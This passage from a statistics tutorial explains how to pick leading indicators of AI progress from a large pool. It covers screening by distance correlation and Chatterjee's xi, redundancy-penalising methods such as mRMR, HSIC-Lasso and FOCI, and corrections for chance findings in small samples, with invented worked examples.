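The same result is a reason not to read xi and Spearman's correlation on one scale. A xi of 0.3 may come from a strong monotonic relation, and Ansari and Rockel suggest that the square root of xi is easier to compare with Spearman's correlation. Xi also gives little information about the shape of a relation. Limbach (2026), in *Dependence functions based on Chatterjee's rank correlation*, constructs three very different relations that all have a xi of 0.25, one of them an ordinary normal scatter with a Pearson correlation of 0.64. He proposes replacing the single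 number with a curve that gives, for each distance on the rank scale, the probability that two values of $y$ drawn at the same $x$ lie within that distance of each other. With a few dozen AI models, a scatterplot is probably more useful than an estimate of this curve.

Spearman's correlation is a reasonable default for AI indicators, with xi or the corrected distance correlation used when there is a specific reason to expect the relation to change direction, as with yearly gains on a benchmark. The forecaster should choose the measure before looking at the results, because trying them all and keeping the one with the smallest p-value would give each useless indicator several chances to pass.

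## How is a small set picked from a large pool?

The simplest way to select from a pool of candidates with a dependence measure is to calculate it for each one and keep those with the highest values. Statisticians call this marginal screening because it scores each candidate without regard to the others.

### Ranking the candidates one at a time

Li, Zhong and Zhu (2012), in *Feature Screening via Distance Correlation Learning*, rank candidates by their squared distance correlation with the target and keep about the top $n/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of observations and the logarithm is natural. The formula gives 6.7 for 20 observations and 3.6 for seven. They round down, so they would keep six and three candidates. Yousuf and Feng (2018), in *Partial Distance Correlation Screening for High Dimensional Time Series*, round up, which gives seven and four.

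These numbers are high for so few observations. The rule leaves about $\log n$ observations for each indicator kept, which is about three when $n$ is 20 and two when $n$ is 7. A linear regression on four indicators and a constant would have five weights to estimate from seven observations, so screening is only a first step. The rule also does not depend on the size of the pool. When $n$ is 20, it keeps seven candidates whether the pool has 20 or 20,000.

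The main argument for the method is a theorem. Call a candidate active if the probabilities for the target, given all the candidates, depend on its value. Li and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{every active candidate is among those kept}) \to 1 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

This is the sure screening property. It holds even if the number of candidates grows much faster than the number of observations, but it requires three assumptions:

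- The observations are independent draws from one distribution.
- Extreme values are very rare, for the candidates and for the target.
- Every active candidate has a squared distance correlation with the target of at least $2cn^{-\kappa}$, where $c$ is a positive constant and $\kappa$ is less than one half. In other words, no active candidate is too weak on its own.

AI data fit the first assumption poorly, since successive models build on each other and capability rises over the years. The theorem also guarantees less than its name suggests. It covers only missed candidates, so a set that contains every active candidate and fifty useless ones satisfies it. It gives no sample size at which the probability becomes high, because the constants in the bound are unknown. It applies to a cut-off at $cn^{-\kappa}$, which a forecaster cannot calculate. The $n/\log n$ rule is a convention that Li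 and colleagues took from earlier work on Pearson's correlation, and they call the choice of cut-off an important open question.

In one of their simulations, four of 2,000 candidates affected the target, two of them only through their product. With 200 observations and 37 candidates kept, selecting by distance correlation kept all four in 58% of 500 runs, compared with 3% for Pearson's correlation. Keeping 111 candidates raised distance correlation's success rate to 82%, but in one run out of twenty, at least 345 would have been needed to include all four. When the relation was close to a straight line, both measures succeeded in 96% of runs.

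Li and colleagues also screened 6,319 mouse genes with only 30 observations, which is closer to the situation in AI forecasting. A model using the two top-ranked genes had an adjusted $R^2$ of 96.8%, compared with 84.5% for a rival method's top two. This is weak evidence because they used the same 30 observations to choose the genes and fit the model. With thousands of genes to choose from, some pair would probably fit well by chance.

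### Near-copies and hidden partners

Marginal ranking has two weaknesses that a better dependence measure cannot fix. The following example illustrates the first, using six candidates for 40 imaginary AI models. Three candidates are near-copies of training compute, one is research headcount, which has a hump-shaped relation with the target, and the last two are noise. The numbers are invented values of a dependence measure that runs from 0 to 1, such as squared distance correlation.

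| Candidate (invented) | Dependence with target | With compute estimate | With headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute estimate | 0.60 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Training cost | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Number of chips | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Research headcount | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Noise series A | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Noise series B | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

A forecaster with room for two indicators would choose the compute estimate and training cost, although training cost adds almost nothing to the compute estimate. Headcount carries separate information but ranks fourth, so it is left out. The $n/\log n$ rule would not fix this, because for 40 observations it allows ten indicators and would keep the whole pool.

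The other weakness concerns indicators that matter only jointly. *A simple measure of conditional dependence* (Azadkia and Chatterjee, 2019) gives an example. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let $Y$ be their sum with any whole number dropped, so that 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Together, $X_1$ and $X_2$ determine $Y$ exactly. But $X_2$ alone gives no information about $Y$, because $X_1$ is equally likely to shift $Y$ to any point between 0 and 1. $Y$ and $X_2$ are therefore independent, so every valid measure of dependence between them is zero.

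AI indicators are unlikely to combine in exactly this way, but milder versions are plausible. More compute might raise capability a lot when there is enough new training data and hardly at all when there isn't. Each indicator would look weaker alone than it is in combination. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking can miss such indicators and suggest repeating the screening in rounds, though they have no theory for the repeated version.

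### Subtracting the overlap

The usual remedy for near-copies is to reward dependence with the target and penalise dependence on the indicators already chosen. This approach has the name minimum redundancy, maximum relevance, or mRMR. In its common stepwise form, the forecaster first takes the candidate with the highest dependence $D$ on the target. At each later step, the forecaster adds the candidate $k$ with the highest value of

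$$D(X_k, Y) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} D(X_k, X_j)$$

where $S$ is the set chosen so far and $|S|$ is its size.

In the invented pool, the compute estimate is picked first. Training cost then scores $0.57 - 0.96 = -0.39$, the number of chips also scores −0.39, and headcount scores $0.25 - 0.10 = 0.15$. The noise series score 0.03 and −0.01. Headcount has the highest score, so it is correctly picked second.

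The third step is less reassuring because it selects training cost, which is as much a copy of compute as before. Averaging its overlap with the two chosen indicators gives $(0.96 + 0.10)/2 = 0.53$, which lowers the penalty and raises its score to 0.04, the highest of those left. Noise series A is close behind at 0.025. The method ranks the indicators but doesn't determine when to stop, and the forecaster would have done best to stop at two.

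Yamada, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2012), in *High-Dimensional Feature Selection by Feature-Wise Kernelized Lasso*, choose all the indicators in a single calculation. Their HSIC-Lasso combines the kernel-based measure HSIC with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero. They look for the weighted sum of the candidates' similarity tables that comes closest to the target's table. Expanding the squared error and dropping a constant gives the quantity to minimise:

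$$-\sum_k \alpha_k\, D(X_k,Y) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k,l}\alpha_k\alpha_l\, D(X_k,X_l) + \lambda\sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad \alpha_k \ge 0$$

Here $D$ is HSIC and $\alpha_k$ is the weight of candidate $k$. The first sum rewards relevance and the second penalises overlap. The user sets the constant $\lambda$, which penalises every weight and pushes those of weak candidates to zero. Every local minimum of this problem is also a global minimum, so a computer can find the best solution quickly, whereas a stepwise search can get stuck with an early choice.

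*Ultra High-Dimensional Nonlinear Feature Selection for Big Biological Data* (2016) scales HSIC first and gives a stepwise way to solve the problem, with the score

$$c_k = D(X_k,Y) - \sum_{j\,:\,\alpha_j>0} \alpha_j\, D(X_k,X_j)$$

This is the same subtraction as in mRMR, except that it uses the fitted weights instead of a plain average. A candidate enters when its score reaches $\lambda$.

If the numbers in the invented table are scaled HSIC values, the compute estimate enters as $\lambda$ falls to 0.60, and its weight is then $0.60 - \lambda$. Training cost scores $0.57 - 0.96(0.60 - \lambda)$, which is always slightly below $\lambda$, so its weight stays at zero. Headcount enters at $\lambda = 0.21$. At $\lambda = 0.10$ the weights are 0.49 for compute, 0.10 for headcount and zero for everything else, which is the right answer. Below about $\lambda = 0.04$, noise series A also enters,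 because it overlaps with no other indicator and the redundancy penalty barely affects it.

Training cost is only narrowly excluded. If its dependence with the target had been 0.59 instead of 0.57, it would have entered at $\lambda = 0.35$, well before headcount, and a sample of 40 models is too small to distinguish those two values. Yamada and colleagues mention stability selection, which runs the method on many random subsets of the data and counts how often each indicator is selected. They suggest it for handling large samples, but it would also show which indicators replace one another from run to run.

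Neither method helps with indicators that matter only in combination, because both measure dependence between two variables at a time. In theory, HSIC-Lasso always gives zero weight to a candidate that has no dependence on the target on its own, because it has no relevance to offset the penalty.

### Allowing for the target's own past

An indicator is a leading indicator only if it improves on what the target's own past already tells. Partial distance correlation is one way to build this requirement into the ranking. Let $R^2(x,y)$ be the squared distance correlation of $x$ and $y$, and let $z$ be the information that the forecaster already has. Then

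$$R^*(x,y;z) = \frac{R^2(x,y) - R^2(x,z)\,R^2(y,z)}{\sqrt{1-R^4(x,z)}\,\sqrt{1-R^4(y,z)}}$$

The numerator subtracts the dependence expected between $x$ and $y$ merely because both are related to $z$. If $z$ is the compute estimate in the invented pool, headcount rises to the top with a value of 0.24. The two noise series have values of 0.06 and 0.02, and the near-copies fall to the bottom, with −0.03 for training cost and −0.05 for the number of chips.

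Yousuf and Feng put the target's recent values into $z$. They treat each series' values from one month ago, two months ago and so on as separate candidates. When they assess an older value of a series, they also put its newer values into $z$. Otherwise a value from three months ago could look useful just because it resembles last month's.

The test used 200 simulated time points and 500 series, each at three delays, giving 1,500 candidates. In one nonlinear model with four relevant candidates, the forecaster had to keep the top 61 in the median run to catch all four. Ranking by ordinary distance correlation required keeping 488. A second version of the method, which also conditions on strong indicators found at shorter delays, reduced the 61 to 34. In a linear model where the target's past was irrelevant, conditioning on it did no harm, as the median number to keep was 7, against 11 for the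 ordinary ranking.

These gains depend on conditions that AI series rarely meet. Yousuf and Feng assume that the series are stationary, meaning that their statistical behaviour stays the same over time, and that observations far apart in time are nearly independent. Training compute that multiplies every year is not stationary. Its yearly growth rate might be, but taking growth rates loses one observation and usually makes the noise more prominent. Yousuf and Feng leave series with structural breaks to future research.

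The formula can also miss conditional dependence. In the example with the dropped whole number, $X_2$ determines $Y$ completely once $X_1$ is known. But $R^2(Y,X_2)$ and $R^2(X_1,X_2)$ are both zero, so the partial distance correlation of $Y$ and $X_2$ given $X_1$ is also zero.

### FOCI

Azadkia and Chatterjee developed a measure that does detect this. It extends Chatterjee's xi and gives the share of the remaining uncertainty about the target that a new candidate removes. Its theoretical value is 0 if the candidate adds nothing to the indicators already chosen, and 1 if it makes the target fully predictable.

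To estimate it, let $R_i$ be the rank of observation $i$ on the target. Find the observation $N(i)$ that is closest to $i$ on the chosen indicators, then the observation $M(i)$ that is closest on the chosen indicators and the new candidate together. The estimate is

$$T_n = \frac{\sum_i \big(\min\{R_i, R_{M(i)}\} - \min\{R_i, R_{N(i)}\}\big)}{\sum_i \big(R_i - \min\{R_i, R_{N(i)}\}\big)}$$

Suppose an AI model has rank 20 on capability, its closest neighbour on compute has rank 12, and its closest neighbour on compute and headcount together has rank 18. It adds $18 - 12 = 6$ to the numerator and $20 - 12 = 8$ to the denominator, so adding headcount closes three quarters of the gap. In 1,000 simulated observations of the dropped-whole-number example, $T_n$ for $X_2$ alone was usually between −0.07 and 0.07, but given $X_1$ it was between 0.88 and 0.94.

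Azadkia and Chatterjee use this measure in a selection method called Feature Ordering by Conditional Independence (FOCI):

1. Put all candidates on a common scale, and choose the one with the highest $T_n$ on its own.
2. Add the candidate with the highest $T_n$ given those already chosen.
3. Repeat step 2 until the highest $T_n$ is zero or negative, then stop without adding that candidate. If no candidate has a positive $T_n$ at step 1, keep none.

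FOCI's stopping rule doesn't require the user to set a cut-off or penalty. The rule makes sense when the chosen indicators are already good, because adding a useless variable then makes the neighbours less similar on the good indicators, which tends to make $T_n$ negative. It offers much less protection when every candidate is useless. Each $T_n$ is then about as likely to be positive as negative, so the highest of a hundred is almost certainly positive and FOCI keeps at least one useless indicator.

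FOCI can also fail on the example that motivates it. Step 1 ranks each candidate on its own, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both useless alone, so only luck would put one of them first. The method needs at least one member of a combination to be predictive by itself.

The theorem behind FOCI includes this requirement. Azadkia and Chatterjee call a set of indicators sufficient if the rest of the pool adds no predictive power to it. They prove that FOCI finds a sufficient set with a probability that approaches 1 as $n$ grows, provided that any insufficient set can gain at least a fixed amount of predictive power from one more candidate. They also assume that the relation is reasonably smooth and that extreme values are rare. The entire pool is always sufficient, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the set FOCI finds is small. Azadkia and Chatterjee say they do not know how to prove that it is.

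The best-known test of FOCI uses the target

$$Y = X_1X_2 + \sin(X_1X_3)$$

where all candidates are independent and normally distributed. Published success rates differ. Azadkia and Chatterjee used 1,000 candidates and 2,000 observations, and FOCI selected exactly $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ more than 90% of the time. Pavasovic, Lopez-Paz and colleagues (2025), in *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective for Better Feature Learning*, report 70% with 2,000 observations and only 100 candidates. A smaller pool should be easier, and they do not explain the discrepancy, so the true rate for this test is uncertain. Both results are far better than those of the lasso and other linear methods, which almost never found the correct set.

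Both tests are also much easier than forecasting AI progress, because the target has no noise, the candidates do not overlap, and there are 2,000 observations. If the spread of $T_n$ for a useless candidate shrinks with the square root of $n$, as Azadkia and Chatterjee conjecture for the first step, a range of ±0.07 at 1,000 observations becomes about ±0.4 at 30. Later steps are harder because near neighbours become scarcer with each indicator added. Azadkia and Chatterjee believe that the error with two chosen indicators and one candidate shrinks only with the cube root of $n$, so halving it would take eight times as many observations.

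A second test by Pavasovic and colleagues is more relevant to near-copies. They made four noisy versions of each of 60 curves, 240 candidates in all, and used 100 observations. FOCI kept six candidates, and a model built on them had a mean squared error of 0.030 on test data. A simple marginal method had a slightly lower error, 0.028, but kept 24 candidates. The team's own method, which adjusts the weights on all candidates at once, did better than both, keeping two candidates with an error of 0.016.

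Azadkia and Chatterjee found a similar trade-off on three real datasets when they fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to the variables that FOCI selected. For spam detection, FOCI kept 14 of 57 variables and the error rose from 0.040 to 0.045. For Polish bankruptcies, it kept 5 of 64 and the error rose from 0.020 to 0.022. The smallest of the three datasets had 4,601 observations.

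### Does an indicator add anything to the common trend?

Many AI indicators probably reflect a few underlying forces, such as total investment in the field. If so, what matters about patents, for example, is whether they contain any information beyond those forces. Fan, Wang and Zhao (2024), in *Conditional nonparametric variable screening by neural factor regression*, propose a formal test. They assume that the candidates $X$ follow

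$$X = BF + u$$

where $F$ is a small number of unobserved common factors, $B$ records how strongly each candidate responds to them, and $u$ is the part specific to each candidate. The test asks whether the expected target changes with candidate $X_j$ when $F$ stays fixed. This is equivalent to testing whether the candidate's specific part matters.

The procedure has four steps. Fan and colleagues first approximate the factors by weighted averages of many candidates, in which the specific parts largely cancel. Next they train a neural network to predict the target from these averages and $X_j$. Then they calculate the slope of the prediction with respect to $X_j$ at every observation. They smooth these slopes, because the standard type of network they use consists of flat pieces joined at sharp edges and its raw slopes jump. Finally, they calculate the average of

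$$\exp(t \times \text{slope}) - 1$$

for a chosen number $t$, correct it for bias, and compare it with a normal distribution. If the candidate adds nothing, all the slopes are near zero and so is the average. The exponential is useful for humped relations. The positive slopes on one side and the negative slopes on the other could cancel in a plain average, but the exponential makes the positive ones count for more.

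Fan and colleagues apply the test to asset prices and macroeconomic time series, which have long records. They suggest setting aside about $\log n$ observations to find the weights for the averages. With 30 AI models, that would be three observations, too few to find the weights, and the remaining 27 would be too few to train the network. A cruder but feasible version predicts both the target and the candidate from a simple average of the other indicators, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are related. It lacks the formal guarantees but addresses the same question.

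### Averaging instead of selecting

A forecaster can also skip selection and use the common factors as predictors. The standard tool is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the indicators that varies most between observations, then a second average uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The forecaster then uses the first few averages as predictors.

Averaging near-copies of an indicator can reduce error. If three records of training compute have independent errors with equal variance, their average has an error variance one third as large. Selecting only one record would lose this gain. Averaging also avoids an arbitrary choice between candidates whose scores differ by less than the sampling error. But if all three records come from the same press report, they share its errors, and averaging does not reduce them.

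Principal component analysis ignores the target, however. Tu and Gao (2025) point out in *A Supervised Screening and Regularized Factor-Based Method for Time Series Forecasting* that the averages with the most variance may have little to do with what the forecaster wants to predict. In the invented pool, half of the candidates are versions of compute, so the first average would be mostly compute, and headcount would have little influence. Adding ten more copies of compute would make this worse without adding any information about AI progress. The result depends on how many versions of each quantity the compilers of a database happened to include.

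Tu and Gao combine selection and averaging in four steps:

1. Calculate each candidate's correlation with the later value of the target, and drop the weak ones.
2. Multiply each remaining candidate by its slope in a simple regression of the target on that candidate, so that better predictors have more influence.
3. Extract the principal components.
4. Use the lasso to choose among the components, and forecast from those that remain.

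In simulations with 500 candidates and 100 time points, strict screening worked better when the useful signals were strong, and looser screening worked better when they were weak or the data were noisy. A forecaster doesn't know in advance which case applies. Tu and Gao choose the cut-off by testing several on successively longer stretches of the record. This is difficult with seven yearly values.

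All four steps rely on straight-line relations, so a humped indicator such as headcount would probably drop out in step 1. Yousuf and Feng screen indicators with partial distance correlation, which can keep a humped one, and then average those that remain. The forecast is still a straight-line function of that average. When they forecast US employment and personal income, using averages of screened indicators generally gave smaller errors than using individually selected indicators.

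Averaging also has practical drawbacks. It requires values of every indicator for the same AI models or dates, but AI datasets have many gaps, and someone has to keep collecting all the series. A weighted average of forty indicators is harder to question than a list of three, and the reason for a sudden change in the forecast may not be obvious.

With data on a few dozen AI models, a reasonable compromise is to group nearly identical indicators by hand, average within each group, and select among the groups. Compute, cost and number of chips would become one indicator. A forecaster can often recognise without statistics that two series measure the same thing, and each merger leaves one less choice to make from the data. The forecaster should group the series before looking at how they relate to the target, since otherwise the grouping becomes another way to search for a good fit.

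## How often does chance alone produce a convincing indicator?

Every selection method keeps the candidates with the highest scores, and in a large pool some useless candidates score highly by luck. Suppose a forecaster tests 200 candidate indicators that have no relation to AI capability or to one another. At the usual 5% significance level, each has a one in twenty chance of passing, so ten pass on average. The probability that none passes is $0.95^{200}$, less than 1 in 28,000.

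Adding a few real indicators to the pool does not change this much. Suppose five of the 200 have a true correlation of 0.6 with the target and the forecaster has 20 observations. About four of the five will pass, along with about ten of the 195 useless ones, so roughly 70% of the indicators that pass are false selections. A 5% test limits only the share of useless indicators that pass, so false selections can still make up any share of the indicators selected.

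### How high a chance correlation can get

Hero and Rajaratnam (2011), in *Large Scale Correlation Screening*, use a geometric argument. Subtract the mean from a series of $n$ observations and scale the result to length 1. The series is now a point on a sphere, and the correlation between two series is the cosine of the angle between their points. A series unrelated to the target is equally likely to land anywhere on the sphere. Its correlation with the target is above $\rho$ or below $-\rho$ if it lands close enough to the target's point or to the opposite point, which has the probability

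$$P_0 = \frac{\int_\rho^1 (1-r^2)^{(n-4)/2}\,dr}{\int_0^1 (1-r^2)^{(n-4)/2}\,dr}$$

The denominator makes $P_0$ equal to 1 when $\rho$ is 0. The formula holds for normal data and for a wider class of distributions, including some with frequent extreme values.

With one target and $p$ independent useless candidates, the expected number of chance passes is $pP_0$. The theory of Firouzi, Rajaratnam and Hero (2013), in *Predictive Correlation Screening*, gives the probability of at least one as approximately $1 - e^{-pP_0}$. Setting this to one half gives the median of the largest correlation, and setting it to 5% gives a safe cut-off. For 200 candidates the results are:

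| Observations | Cut-off for a single test at 5% | Median of the largest chance correlation | Cut-off with a 5% risk of any chance pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

With seven AI systems, the best of 200 useless indicators typically accounts for 84% of the variation in the target. This figure assumes independent observations. Trends shared between series are a separate source of false selections and make high correlations even more common.

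The expected number of false selections rises quickly as the cut-off falls. With 20 observations and 200 useless candidates, it is 0.05 at a cut-off of 0.73, 0.7 at 0.62, 5 at 0.50 and 16 at 0.40.

The increase is more abrupt when a forecaster compares every variable with every other, because there are so many pairs. Hero and Rajaratnam identify a critical correlation threshold below which the number of variables that correlate with at least one other by chance rises rapidly towards the whole pool. For 500 unrelated variables, this threshold is 0.41 with 100 observations, 0.56 with 50, 0.96 with ten and 0.9997 with six.

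Chance can make unrelated indicators look like near-copies of each other. Two hundred indicators form 19,900 pairs. If the indicators were all unrelated and each had ten observations, about eight pairs would still have a correlation beyond ±0.9. A rule that drops one indicator from every such pair would therefore discard some that are not copies of any other.

Adding observations helps much more than shrinking the pool of candidates. Hero and Rajaratnam (2015), in *Foundational principles for large scale inference*, give the example of 10,000 variables and 100 observations, where doubling the observations allows a million times as many variables at the same false positive rate. The formula gives a similar result at the scale of AI data. With the cut-off fixed at 0.73, going from 20 observations to 40 would allow the pool to grow from 200 candidates to more than half a million. Starting from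 20 observations and 200 candidates, cutting the pool to 20 lowers the safe cut-off only from 0.73 to 0.64, while doubling the observations lowers it to 0.55.

### Counting all the tests

Forecasters usually test more candidates than there are indicators on their list. A forecaster who doesn't know how far an indicator leads capability might try four lags of each one, which turns 200 candidates into 800. If all 800 were independent, 40 would pass by chance, and the median of the largest correlation would rise to 0.68 with 20 observations and 0.95 with seven. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring lags of a smooth series are nearly identical. But lags also reduce the number of observations. With seven yearly values, a one-year lag leaves only six pairs.

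Flexible dependence measures give the forecaster more choices. If the forecaster tries Spearman's correlation, xi and distance correlation on every candidate and accepts a pass on any of them, a useless candidate has a 5% to 15% chance of passing, depending on how closely the measures agree. On average, between 10 and 30 of the 200 would then pass. Trying different kernel widths and numbers of neighbours, taking logarithms, and choosing between two capability targets would multiply the number of tests again.

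Investors have the same problem. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) describes how developers try many variations of an investment strategy on the same historical data. It reports that this practice is now thought to be a primary reason why strategies that look good on past data disappoint in use. Anyone assessing such a strategy, or an AI indicator, needs to know how many others its developer tried and dropped.

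### Butter in Bangladesh

*Stupid Data Miner Tricks* (Leinweber, 1995), the best-known warning, is a deliberate joke written to show investors what an unrestricted search can produce. Leinweber searched a United Nations database covering 140 countries for series that matched about ten annual closing values of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Bangladeshi butter production alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.75. Adding American butter and cheese production raised it to 0.95, and adding sheep populations raised it to 0.99. Leinweber calls the result useless outside the fitted years.

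Finding such a match required little luck. With ten independent observations, an unrelated series reaches an $R^2$ of 0.75 about once in 840 tries, so searching six series for each of 140 countries would produce about one match on average. Stock prices and farm output also both tend to rise over time, which probably made a chance match even more likely.

Leinweber then dropped the farm data and used only the year. A polynomial with ten coefficients passed exactly through the ten closing values from 1983 to 1992 but predicted −64,311 for 1993, when the actual value was about 445. After he added that value and one more coefficient, the fit was perfect again, and the prediction for 1994 was 82,931.

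He warns, incorrectly, that of 100 regressions significant at the 95% level, five are there by chance. About five of every 100 regressions on useless data would be significant, but the share of significant regressions that are due to chance depends on how many real relations were in the pool. In the example at the start of this section, that share was about 70%.

### Smith's simulations

Smith (2018), in *Step away from stepwise*, tested stepwise regression on simulated data. The method starts with an empty model, adds the candidate with the lowest p-value, and repeats this until no remaining candidate has a p-value below 0.05. Smith generated five variables that determined the target and between 5 and 995 that had no effect on it. He used 100 observations to fit each model and another 100 to test it, and ran a million simulations for each setting. The error in the table is the root mean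 square error, the square root of the average squared error.

| Candidates | Useless share of selected variables | All five true variables selected | Error on fitted data | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 60% | 19.3 | 21.1 |
| 50 | 37% | 55% | 18.0 | 22.6 |
| 100 | 60% | 50% | 16.0 | 24.9 |
| 200 | 85% | 42% | 9.7 | 31.6 |
| 500 | 96% | 26% | 0.0 | 37.4 |

The target in this set-up has a standard deviation of about 26, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 26. With 200 candidates, stepwise regression did worse than that, even with 100 observations and five real predictors among the candidates.

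The number of false selections also grew faster than you would expect from simple arithmetic. With 200 candidates, a 5% test should admit about ten useless variables, for a total of around 15, but the average model had 27. Each chance match reduces the unexplained error in the fitted data, which makes the next one look more significant. With 500 candidates, the procedure kept about 97 variables for 100 observations and fitted the data perfectly.

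Smith concludes that theory or expert opinion should determine the initial list. His results support a short list, but they don't show that every automatic search fails. He selected candidates at an uncorrected 5% significance level, and a stricter level would have kept out most of the useless ones. His candidates were also independent of one another, whereas an AI indicator selected by mistake may be a proxy for a real predictor and still have some predictive value.

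### Corrections for many tests

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the overall error rate by the number of tests. With 200 candidates and an overall error rate of 5%, a candidate is selected only if its p-value is at most $0.05/200 = 0.00025$. The probability of one or more false selections, called the family-wise error rate, is then at most 5%, however the candidates are related. The correction works with any dependence measure that has a valid p-value. A permutation test needs at least 3,999 shuffles to produce a p-value that small. Shuffling is slow on large datasets, so Gao and colleagues derive approximations for distance correlation, but shuffling takes little time with a few dozen AI systems.

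With seven systems, even an indicator that ranks them all perfectly fails the correction in a two-sided test. Seven values have 5,040 possible orders, so the indicator's p-value is 2/5040, or 0.0004. If the forecaster declared the expected direction in advance, the p-value is 1/5040, or 0.0002, and the indicator just passes. Swapping two neighbouring systems in the ranking raises the p-value to 7/5040, and the indicator fails again. With 800 candidates, a perfect ranking fails even if the direction was declared in advance.

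With 20 observations, the correction is usable but makes real correlations much harder to detect. An indicator with a true correlation of 0.6 passes an ordinary 5% test about 83% of the time and the corrected test about 18% of the time. With 40 observations, it passes the corrected test about 70% of the time.

A better version accounts for near-copies. The forecaster shuffles the target, calculates the measure for every candidate, and records only the largest value. After a few thousand shuffles, an indicator passes if its real value exceeds 95% of these maxima. Fifty versions of training compute then count for little more than one. The forecaster can also take the maximum across lags and measures, as long as all of them are on a common scale. Leinweber recommends an even broader check: running the whole model-building process on random data to see whether the results look similar.

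He also notes that shuffling destroys the order of the data, which is a weakness when such tests are used on time series. An alternative is to shift the whole target series by some number of months and move the values that run past the end to the beginning. But a record of 20 months has only 20 such positions, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, and no result could stay significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

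Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure is more lenient. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false selections among the indicators kept. The forecaster sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and keeps the first $k$ indicators, where $q$ is the rate to be tolerated. Suppose that 200 candidates have the smallest p-values 0.0001, 0.0008, 0.0014, 0.0030 and 0.0042, and that $q$ is 10%. The limits are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015, 0.0020 and 0.0025. If none of the later p-values is below its limit either, the forecaster keeps three indicators. Bonferroni's correction at 10% would keep one.

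The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to have a certain kind of positive dependence, which AI indicators may not have. Benjamini and Yekutieli's version allows any dependence by dividing every limit by $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m$. For 200 candidates this sum is 5.9, and this version keeps none of the indicators in the example. Both procedures can use p-values from nonparametric measures, and both fail with time series if the p-values are wrong.

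A low false discovery rate is also only an average over many searches, and a forecaster with one dataset makes just one. When indicators overlap heavily, a rate of 10% may mean no false selections in nine searches out of ten and only false selections in the other.

### Knockoffs

Barber and Candès's knockoff method avoids p-values by giving each indicator an artificial rival. The rival, or knockoff, has the same relationships with the other candidates as the original does, but the computer generates it without looking at the target. The forecaster then calculates

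$$W_j = D(X_j, Y) - D(\tilde X_j, Y)$$

where $D$ is a dependence measure and $\tilde X_j$ is the knockoff of $X_j$. For a useless candidate, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative values estimates the number of useless candidates with large positive values. The forecaster keeps every candidate with $W_j \ge t$, where $t$ is the smallest threshold that satisfies

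$$\frac{1 + \#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

The method works with any dependence measure, and in theory it controls the false discovery rate even when there are more candidates than observations. It also tests whether a candidate adds information beyond the rest of the pool, which is closer to what a forecaster wants to know than whether the candidate is predictive on its own.

Three features make it a poor fit for AI indicators:

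- Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method must keep at least ten indicators at $q = 10\%$, or none. A forecaster who wants three indicators would have to accept a rate of 33%.
- Building the knockoffs requires the joint distribution of the candidates. For 200 candidates, even the variances and covariances amount to 20,100 numbers, and 20 observations cannot determine them.
- The knockoff of a near-copy has to resemble the original closely, so the two get similar scores and $W_j$ is close to zero.

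The standard method also assumes independent observations, so it does not apply directly to time series.

### Splitting the data

In stability selection, the forecaster keeps the candidates that a search selects in most random halves of the data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved a limit on the expected number of false selections:

$$E(\text{false selections}) \le \frac{s^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}$$

Here $s$ is the average number of candidates selected from each half, $\pi$ is the required share of halves, and $p$ is the size of the pool. If each search selects four of 200 candidates and the forecaster keeps those that appear in 90% of the halves, the limit is $16/(0.8 \times 200) = 0.1$. The proof assumes that the search does better than random guessing and is equally likely to select each useless candidate. The second assumption fails if the pool contains a useless near-copy of a real indicator.

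The method works with any selection procedure, including one based on xi or distance correlation. With time series, the forecaster would have to draw blocks of consecutive dates instead of single observations. The drawback is that the method halves the sample. With 20 observations, each half has ten, and at that size the best of 200 useless candidates typically has a correlation of 0.82. A real indicator has to rank near the top despite such chance correlations in nine out of ten halves.

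Sample splitting uses one part of the data to choose indicators and the other to test them. Only the chosen indicators are tested, so the correction for multiple tests is mild. But the smaller samples usually reduce the chance of detecting a real indicator by more than the milder correction raises it. Suppose a forecaster has 20 observations and 200 candidate indicators. The forecaster uses ten observations to pick the top five candidates and the other ten to test those five with Bonferroni's correction. An indicator with a true correlation of 0.6 has roughly a one in three chance of reaching the top five and then about a one in four chance of passing the test. Its overall chance is about 8%, compared with 18% for a corrected test of all 200 candidates on all 20 observations.

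Splitting the data into one part for the search and another for the test works with any measure. Its main advantage is that the test remains valid even if the search was too informal to count the tries. For time series, the later data should form the test part, preferably after a gap, because values just before and after the split resemble each other.

That advantage disappears if the forecaster looks at the test data repeatedly. Leinweber warns that each look is a little more data mining. Smith reran his simulation with 100 candidates, all useless. In 8% of runs, the model's error on the new data was within 10% of its error on the fitted data, which could easily pass for success. A forecaster who tried 25 such models would have an 88% chance of finding at least one with errors this close. Comparing the models with a simple forecast would have been more revealing, because their error on new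 data averaged 23.8, while predicting the mean every time would have given about 20.

Firouzi and colleagues save money by collecting data in two stages. They measure every variable on a few samples, then measure only the promising ones on the remaining samples. This could suit AI indicators that are expensive to collect. However, their final model uses the data from both stages, so its fit is not an independent test.

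### Reality checks

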